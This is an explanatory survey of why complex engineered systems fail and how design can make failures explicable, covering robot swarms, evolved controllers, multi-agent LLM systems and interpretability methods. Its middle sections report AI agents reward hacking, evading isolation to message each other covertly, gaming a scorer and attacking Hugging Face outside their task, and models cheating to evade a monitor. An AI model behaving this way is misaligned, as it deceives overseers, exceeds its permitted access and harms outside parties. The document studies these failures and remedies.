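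*On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* (Bjerknes and Winfield, 2013) describes tests of ten real robots that used infrared light instead of radio. Robots that could see a beacon kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots whose view was blocked, which made the group drift towards the beacon. A single robot couldn't tell which direction the beacon was in, and the drift needed at least five robots.

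The researchers disabled one or two robots and measured how long the others took to leave them behind.

| Fault | Average time to leave the failed robots behind |
|---|---|
| None, for comparison | 328 seconds |
| One robot completely dead | 387 seconds |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 seconds |
| One robot with only its motors dead | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with only their motors dead | 1,279 seconds |

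In the last case, the swarm broke down completely in four of the ten runs. Even in the other six, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the broken ones.

Adding robots makes this worse. A larger swarm is wider and moves more slowly, so Bjerknes and Winfield estimate that a swarm of N robots needs t = 87.9 × N seconds to escape from a robot with dead motors. A larger swarm also has more robots that could break down during that time. If T is the average time before a robot breaks down, the probability that a given robot is still working after time t is p = e^(−t/T). They assume that the swarm survives if at least 90% of its robots are still working:

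R = Σ C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0.9N to N

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots out of N. The formula gives these reliabilities:

| Robots | Breakdown after 8 hours on average | Breakdown after 24 hours on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.97 | over 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 40 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| 60 | 0.11 | 0.94 |

Making each robot break down less often helps much more than adding robots. With the longer time between breakdowns, a swarm can grow to about 70 robots before its reliability falls to 0.9.

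The trend is more trustworthy than the exact numbers. The escape time and the 90% threshold come from trials with ten robots, the 8-hour figure comes from a study of other machines, and the model treats every breakdown as the worst kind. But to show that swarms aren't automatically robust, Bjerknes and Winfield only needed one swarm that becomes less reliable as it grows.

Winfield and Nembrini had identified the anchoring problem years before by asking what each fault would do to the group, which didn't require predicting the swarm's exact movements. Repair is harder, because a robot with dead motors still sends normal signals. Both papers propose something like an immune system, in which robots detect a faulty neighbour and isolate it. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) instead suggests dealing with gradual faults before they hinder the swarm. In almost all its tests, this worked at least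 as well as reacting to faults afterwards. With either remedy, the designer builds a separate component to handle faults instead of expecting fault handling to emerge.

### High scores for the wrong solution

With search, failures often start with a flaw in the scoring. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects examples from researchers who use artificial evolution. In one, a program evolved controllers for stopping a landing aircraft and penalised those that put too much force on it. Some controllers produced a force so large that the simulator couldn't represent it and recorded it as zero. They got perfect scores for landings that would have destroyed a real aircraft.

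In one experiment, Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each new mutant separately and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop copying when they received the inputs used in the test, and to copy quickly everywhere else. Ofria then changed the inputs so that the organisms could no longer recognise the test. They evolved to use the faster method only some of the time, at random, so some of them still passed.

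Someone who knew the largest number the simulator could handle might have anticipated the aircraft problem, but only if they thought to ask what would happen beyond it. The usual repair is to correct the score or the simulator and run the search again, but the new run may find another gap, as happened to Ofria. We can't tell from these stories how often any of this happens, because people collected them for being surprising.

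The same problem affects the training of current language models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but found a way to reach the original and copied it. Training rewarded the result, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI later found that cheating had increased during the training runs it reviewed.

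A score can also be correct without determining how a system will behave in new conditions. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the early stage of an epidemic. If each infected person infects β others per day and recovers at a rate γ, the number of infected people at first grows at a rate of β − γ. Epidemics with different values of β and γ can therefore begin in the same way if the difference between the two is the same, even if they later develop very differently.

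| β | γ | Early growth rate per day | Largest share of people infected at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 6% |

Scoring models on the first few weeks gives no basis for choosing between the two rows. D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in neural networks for images, medical data and text. Networks that differed only in the random choices made during training had almost equal test scores but behaved differently when conditions changed.

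In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) trained one language model 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor".

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) later compared many models under many changes of conditions. Models that did better on the original test usually did better under the new conditions too, although this did not hold for some changes. A designer can therefore use the test to reject a weak model, but it may not help in choosing among models with nearly the same score.

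As with the evolved cleaning robot, the designer has to test the result under the new conditions or learn something about its mechanism. For the epidemic, knowing how long people remain infectious would be enough to choose between the two rows.

### Failures in teams of language models

Systems of language-model agents can fail in all these ways because engineers write the agents' roles, the details of cooperation emerge from the agents' messages, and the underlying models come from training. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) worked with six expert annotators to examine seven such systems on more than 200 tasks. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups.

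| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | about 42% | An agent ignores its role or repeats finished steps |
| Coordination between agents | about 37% | An agent doesn't pass on information that another needs |
| Checking the result | about 21% | An agent approves a program that doesn't work |

In one run, an agent had to log in to a service on another agent's behalf. The agent logging in had instructions that the username was a phone number, but it didn't pass this on and the other agent didn't ask, so the login failed repeatedly. Readers of the messages can see what went wrong but can't easily say which agent was at fault. A more capable model in either role, or a clearer instruction, might have prevented the failure.

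These shares come from seven systems using models that developers have since replaced, so other systems may fail in different proportions. The first two groups account for nearly four-fifths of the failures, which suggests that designers should look at how the agents are organised as well as at the model. When Cemri and colleagues clarified the roles and rearranged the agents in one system, its success rate on programming tasks rose by roughly 15 percentage points, but it still failed most of them.

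### Isolated agents that worked together

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI formed a team that nobody had designed. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws in software. The company had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without access to the internet.

The research organisation METR sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through an internal service for installing software. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

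The agents worked together on ways to fool the scoring program into giving them credit for tasks they couldn't complete. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and others divided the work further. Of 30 agents that METR chose at random, nine had received work that traced back to that one agent. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but would give the others useful information. METR thinks the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone.

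The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They had already worked out the answers the scorer would accept, but they expected it to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI hadn't included such a check.

OpenAI traces the behaviour to several causes. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could work longer were also more likely to join the discussion. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes they generalised this to other channels. During training, some agents had already learned to leave messages for each other in shared systems, and the training had reinforced this.

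The incident was partly an interaction failure. OpenAI blocked each agent's direct access to the internet but gave all of them access to the same installation service, whose makers hadn't designed it to keep users apart. No component was responsible for preventing agents from communicating through it. But the service also had security flaws, and many agents joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their task.

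OpenAI had seen several signs of trouble before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's response, where its report gives one |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training begin leaving notes for each other | |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team observes this and some of the messages |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | Staff trace it to ExploitGym and the message board, but advise that the run need not stop |
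| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents makes the service unavailable | Staff discover that agents had administrator access, take the service offline and close the known routes |
| 7–8 July | Cybersecurity tests resume, and agents build a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity and connects it to Hugging Face | It informs the company and begins containment |

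Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response. It says that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know the message board existed or understand why the communication mattered.

The evidence is stronger for what happened than for why. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and read the original messages, but it relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them and describes those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's account, though METR says it has noted any omission important to its conclusions. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so that part of the explanation rests on OpenAI's review of its own models.

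OpenAI has since restricted its research networks and is expanding its monitoring of agents' written reasoning. In preliminary experiments, it ran the models with the instructions and software it uses in its products, a change that requires no retraining. This cut their tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. But the experiments used the same test in which the problem had occurred, so they don't show that agents would behave as well in a different one.

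### What a better explanation would have changed

The Mars lander's engineers already had the explanation they needed. Adding one sentence about the false signal to the software requirements might have saved the lander. More research on the sensors or the program would have added little unless somebody had compared the two.

An explanation of why a robot swarm stalls can prevent a bad response to motor failure, though not the failure itself. A designer who knew only that the swarm sometimes stalled might add robots to make it more reliable. A designer who knew that partly working robots hold the group in place would expect adding robots to make it less reliable, and would spend the money on better motors or fault detection instead.

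Even a partial explanation would have been enough to reject the evolved aircraft controller, because an engineer who looked at the forces during one landing would have seen the problem without understanding how the controller calculated them. The 100 versions of the language model are a harder case. An explanation of how each version judged sentences could have revealed the ones that ignored word order, but so could a short test with swapped sentences, which takes much less work once somebody suspects the problem. The explanation would have been most valuable if nobody had thought of that test.

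OpenAI's staff didn't need to know why the agents were communicating in order to stop them. By 27 June, responders had traced the activity to ExploitGym and found the message board. Stopping the run and keeping it stopped until the agents had no shared channel would probably have prevented the July attack.

A better explanation might still have led OpenAI to change the training as well as the service. In early July, its staff closed the routes the agents had used, but within days the agents had found another way to exchange messages. OpenAI learned that training was rewarding this kind of communication only after the attack, when it searched its old training records for behaviour it now knew to look for.

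## Designs that make behaviour easier to explain

Designers can make a system's behaviour easier to explain by fixing part of its structure and leaving the rest to arise from interaction, evolution or training. They then have a better idea of where to look when something goes wrong, but the fixed structure may require extra computation or rule out some useful behaviour.

### An explicit plan for choosing between behaviours

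The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that robots like Brooks's stopped becoming more capable partly because their behaviours were hard to combine. In *Modularity and Specialized Learning*, she writes that choosing between behaviours becomes exponentially harder to program as the modules grow in number and complexity. She also thinks designers gave such robots too little chance to learn from experience.

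One of her examples is a robot that patrols an office. It passes the same junction several times on each round and has to leave in a different direction each time. Its sensors show the same corridors on every pass, so the correct direction depends on where it has been or where it needs to go next. A module can detect that a left turn is possible, but it needs information about the robot's other tasks to determine whether to turn left now. The direction the robot is facing is a poor clue, because the robot may have just swerved around a person.

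Bryson's doctoral thesis, *Intelligence by Design* (2001), sets out behaviour-oriented design. Each module has its own memory, in whatever form suits its job. A separate module selects which behaviour runs by following a plan that the designer writes. The plan is a hierarchy of prioritised rules, each pairing a condition with an action. What the modules store and the order in which the rules apply depend on what happens to the robot.

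On one of her robots, a module stores recent sonar readings. If a reading jumps, the module ignores the new value unless it persists for two more readings. The robot therefore keeps track of a wall that briefly fails to reflect the sonar, whereas the robots without memory that Gat described lost track of it. Other modules record collisions and combine all the evidence about obstacles. If the robot turns the wrong way, the designer can check which rule was active and what each module had stored.

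An explicit plan doesn't prevent conflicts, though. The wall-following robot with the protruding arm swung between 0.52 m and 0.57 m from the wall. A plan could give the rule that protects the arm priority over the rule that seeks the wall, but the robot would still swing, because the arm rule stops applying as soon as the robot has backed away. However, a record of the plan would show the two rules alternating, so the designer would soon compare their thresholds.

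The designer writes the plan by hand, so the robot can't learn a new task or acquire a new module. Some researchers also feared that choosing actions centrally would make robots slow to react. In *Cross-Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture*, Bryson gives the example of a dog on its way to the kitchen that should stop to eat a dropped sandwich. She therefore recommends a parallel process that watches for dangers and opportunities and can change what the agent attends to.

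Her evidence there is mainly historical. She finds that designers in four traditions of agent design tended to move towards modules, hierarchical plans and this kind of monitoring, though she acknowledges that a useless feature can spread because it accompanies useful ones. Her robots show that the method can work, but the demonstrations don't measure whether it helps designers find faults faster.

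### Evolving one layer at a time

In *Evolution of a Subsumption Architecture Neurocontroller* (2004), Julian Togelius kept the layers of Brooks's architecture but used artificial evolution to produce their contents. A simulated robot had to approach the correct one of two lights, avoid obstacles on the way, and learn which light was correct by touching them.

He compared four ways of evolving small neural networks to control the robot.

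| Networks | How evolution scored them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One | On the full task from the start | No better than chance |
| One | On approaching the light, then with obstacles added | Learned to approach the light, then lost the ability |
| Three, evolved together | On the full task from the start | No sensible behaviour |
| Three, evolved one after another | On a separate part of the task for each layer | Learned all three parts |

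In the last method, Togelius froze each layer before evolving the next, which protected what the robot could already do. In the second method, evolution could keep altering the whole network, and after 100 generations with obstacles the robots had become worse at approaching the light, even in an empty room.

Dividing the controller also makes the search smaller. In a fully connected network, the number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of neurons. One network of 100 neurons has about 10,000 connections to set, while ten networks of 10 neurons have about 1,000 in total. But the difference between the last two rows can't be due to size, because both methods used the same three networks.

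The layers also made the result easier to explain. Togelius traced how one evolved learning layer worked. It sent 0 to the layer below until the robot touched the wrong light, and from then on it always sent 1. He says this was far simpler than anything he would have designed. The explanation also implies that if the correct light changed and later changed back, the robot would not return to the original light. His trials could not reveal this failure.

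Togelius tested whether separating the layers limited the robot's performance by allowing new connections between the layers of the finished controllers and evolving everything together for another 100 generations. Performance didn't improve, though he treats this as weak evidence. The comparison covers only one simulated task, which he already knew how to divide sensibly. He also gave each layer its own 100 generations, although the two upper layers needed no more than about 30.

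### Contracts between control layers

A frozen layer keeps its abilities, but a new layer can use it in ways the frozen layer's designer never considered. Allen's exploration layer, for instance, had to correct for the way the layer below altered its headings. In *A Quantitative Framework for Layered Multirate Control* (2024), the control theorists Nikolai Matni, Aaron Ames and John Doyle call for a more systematic theory of how such layers fit together. Designers can make the fit explicit with a contract that specifies what each layer assumes about the next and what it guarantees in return.

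As an illustration, take a robot 0.50 m wide with two control layers. A planner draws a path, and a tracker keeps the robot close to it. If e is the robot's distance from the path, suppose that each step of the tracker gives

new e = 0.5e + s + w

where s is how far the path shifts sideways during the step and w is how far bumps in the floor push the robot. The contract might be:

- **Planner.** It assumes that the robot stays within 0.10 m of the path. It guarantees that the path shifts by at most 0.03 m per step and stays at least 0.35 m from every obstacle.
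- **Tracker.** It assumes that the path shifts by at most 0.03 m per step and that bumps push the robot by at most 0.02 m. It guarantees that the robot stays within 0.10 m of the path.

If the robot starts within 0.10 m of the path, its distance from the path at the next step is at most 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.10 m, so it stays within 0.10 m at every step. Half the robot's width plus this error comes to 0.35 m, so the robot never touches an obstacle. The proof doesn't depend on how the planner chooses paths. The planner could even be a trained network that nobody can explain, as long as a simple check rejects any path that breaks the contract.

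The contract also lets engineers calculate the effect of changing one layer. If someone speeds up the planner so that the path can shift by 0.06 m per step, the largest error rises to (0.06 + 0.02) / 0.5 = 0.16 m. The robot may then hit something, and tests on straight paths would not detect the problem.

The contract can make the robot too cautious. The robot refuses to go through a doorway 0.68 m wide because the contract requires 0.70 m, although it would usually get through. Like the proof for the termite-inspired building robots, this proof holds only as long as its assumptions are true.

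### Networks with few connections

Engineers can write such a contract when they know what passes between the layers. In an ordinary trained network, each neuron usually connects to many others, and what passes between them is hard to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes networks that OpenAI trained with far fewer connections. After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest networks. Training still determined which connections remained and what they did.

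The networks learned from Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a piece of text should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it while every other part of the network stayed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network that predicted code equally well. Disabling a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely impaired performance on its task.

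The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes the two types, and an attention head copies the type to the place where the quoted text has to end.

Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict how the complete, unaltered network would fail. This circuit determines whether the network closes a Python list with one bracket or with two, which a list inside another list requires. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and the network gives two closing brackets if the average exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens average 0.20, so the network correctly gives two closing brackets. Two in 40 tokens average only 0.05, so we would expect the network to give one by mistake. The researchers found this mistake on long lists, and ordinary networks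 of similar ability made it too.

Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary networks of similar ability, both to train and to run. If the total number of weights is fixed, making a network sparser makes it less capable. A larger network improves this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still lists this difficulty and the extra computation as problems. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which presents a newer testbed, uses networks with only five layers, trained on children's stories.

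A small circuit may also misrepresent the network it came from. A 2026 replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirms that sparse networks usually have smaller circuits. But the same kind of search also found a circuit of about 30 parts that performed a nonsense task with more than 95% accuracy. The task was to write "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, which the network had no reason to have learned.

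In another test, the network had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The search used only sentences that paired a man's name with a woman's, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Many of the circuits it found failed completely when both names had the same gender, while the full network gave the right answer an average probability of 81%. The replication set the removed parts to zero instead of their average values, which may have made this problem worse. Its criticism applies to the search for circuits and doesn't settle whether sparse training is a good idea.

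In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study single weights without choosing a task in advance. They remove one weight, and a language model writes a short description of where in a text the removal matters. They then test the description on new text. Restoring the weight only in the places described must undo at least three-quarters of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else must undo no more than a quarter.

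| Network | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 15% |
| Sparse, trained on short stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, same design and stories | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, trained on varied text | 0.4% |

In the fairest comparison, between the two networks trained on stories, sparsity raises the share of weights with a reliable short description more than sixfold. But even in the best network, 85% of the remaining weights have no such description. A description also gives only the places where a weight matters, so researchers still have to work out what it contributes there.

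### Confining what a network learns to chosen parts

Sparse training doesn't let the designer choose which part of a network does which job. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to influence this. Normally, each training example can change every weight, but here the designer decides which weights a given example can change. To make some knowledge removable, the designer lets examples of it change only a reserved set of weights, then sets those weights to zero after training.

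Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used an improved version to remove biology from a network of 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. For the same performance on other subjects, the network retained less biology than networks trained without the articles a classifier labelled as biology. Training on general knowledge took 6% more computation. The network needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn the subject, as many as after the strictest filtering. With a method that tries to erase knowledge after training, relearning took 13 million tokens.

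No classifier finds every relevant article, so some go unlabelled. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to confine Spanish to a few parts of a network that was learning English and Spanish. Unlabelled Spanish text could change any weight, but it mostly changed the ones reserved for Spanish. Once part of the network has begun to specialise in Spanish, further Spanish text seems to strengthen that specialisation.

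In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to models that learn to get high scores by cheating, as OpenAI's agents did. In one experiment, a model with 8 billion weights solved arithmetic puzzles, and a monitor could detect only one of several ways to cheat. When the researchers penalised the detected cheating, the model switched to another kind and used it in about 26% of its attempts. With gradient routing, they did not change the score, so the model had nothing to gain from evading the monitor. Instead, they let the detected cases change only a removable set of weights. After they removed those weights, the model almost never cheated, and its share of puzzles solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

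Adding removable weights isn't enough by itself. In an experiment where every example changed both sets of weights, the model still cheated in about 22% of its attempts after one set was removed.

They also tried the method on a model with 32 billion weights, trained on recorded attempts at programming tasks. When they instructed it to cheat on 99 new tasks, it never did, while the untrained model cheated on about 30%. Without that instruction, the method's advantage was less clear. They trained only one model with each method. They warn that useful abilities can end up in the weights they remove, and that the method can fail if the cheating a monitor misses differs too much from the cheating it detects.

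Gradient routing lets the designer know where in the model a behaviour is computed. Ward and colleagues can use this to remove the cheating, but they don't know how the model computes it. They propose three reasons why the method also works on undetected cheating, but have little evidence for choosing between them.

### Modules and single networks in self-driving cars

Developers of self-driving cars have to decide how much structure to build into a system that meets new conditions every day. In a modular design, a perception module lists the objects around the car, a prediction module forecasts their movements and a planning module chooses a path. In an end-to-end design, one network learns to turn sensor data directly into a path or steering and braking commands.

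Suppose a car brakes too late for a cyclist. If its driving system is built from modules, engineers can check whether the cyclist was on the list of detected objects, whether the forecast was wrong, or whether the planner chose a bad action. All three errors may have combined, as errors did in the captioning system of Nushi and colleagues. A single network has no such list to check, so engineers need ablation and patching, which are slower.

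But a list can leave out information the planner needs. For example, a cyclist who glances over one shoulder is probably about to turn. If the list contains only positions and speeds, the planner can't use the glance, however well its designers build or train it, though a single network might learn to use it.

Many developers build a system from separate parts but train those parts together. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system of this kind, with parts for tracking, mapping, forecasting and planning. The parts pass each other learned internal values and also produce outputs that people can read. The system planned better than earlier ones on a standard set of recorded drives.

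That result is less informative than it looks. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024), Li, Yu and colleagues examined systems of this type on the same recordings and found that most of the drives were simple. Systems that received the car's own speed and movement relied mainly on that information and made little use of what they perceived. A perception module can therefore list every cyclist correctly and still have little influence on the planned path.

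Companies describe similar mixtures in their products. In December 2025, the driverless taxi company Waymo described a large model that it trains end to end. The model also produces explicit descriptions of objects and roads, which other software can check. In January 2026, Nvidia described a system for Mercedes-Benz in which an end-to-end network drives while a conventional modular system runs beside it as a safeguard. These are the companies' own accounts, and they don't show how much the added structure contributes to safety. Accident records wouldn't show this either, because the companies' cars also differ in their sensors, maps and driving locations.

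### Limits on learning and misleading names

A general objection to structure is that it reflects the designer's idea of the problem, and the system can't learn a better solution that the structure excludes. The glance over the shoulder is an example. Sutton expects such structure to matter less as computation gets cheaper.

The objection is stronger for some designs than for others. Gradient routing limits which parts of a network certain examples can change but otherwise leaves training unconstrained, and in the biology experiment it used 6% more computation. Weight sparsity constrains every calculation in the network and requires at least 100 times more computation. Togelius found no benefit in joining his layers, but his networks had only a few neurons each, so there may have been little room for evolution to improve them.

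The name of a trained module, like that of a built-in workspace, describes only what its designers wanted it to do. Developers may have trained a "prediction" module to make accurate forecasts, but the planner might not use those forecasts.

Engineers can test whether the planner uses the forecast by patching. They could take a recorded drive, change only the forecast so that the cyclist turns into the car's path, and see whether the planned path changes. If it doesn't, reading the forecast won't explain why the car braked late. Engineers would have to repeat the test whenever they retrain the system, because training can change which information the planner uses.
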